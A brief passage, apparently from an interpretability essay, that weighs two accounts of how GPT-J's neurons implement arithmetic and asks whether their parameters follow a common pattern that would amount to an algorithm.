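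Neither account of language models comes close to this standard. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has 27 adjustable values for each of 4,587 neurons, or about 124,000, and they report no way to predict one neuron's values from another's. Nikankin and colleagues' labels are much shorter, but they omit how strongly each neuron fires and how its contribution fits with the rest. At this level, whether GPT-J has an algorithm depends on whether its neurons' values follow a common pattern like the one in the small networks.
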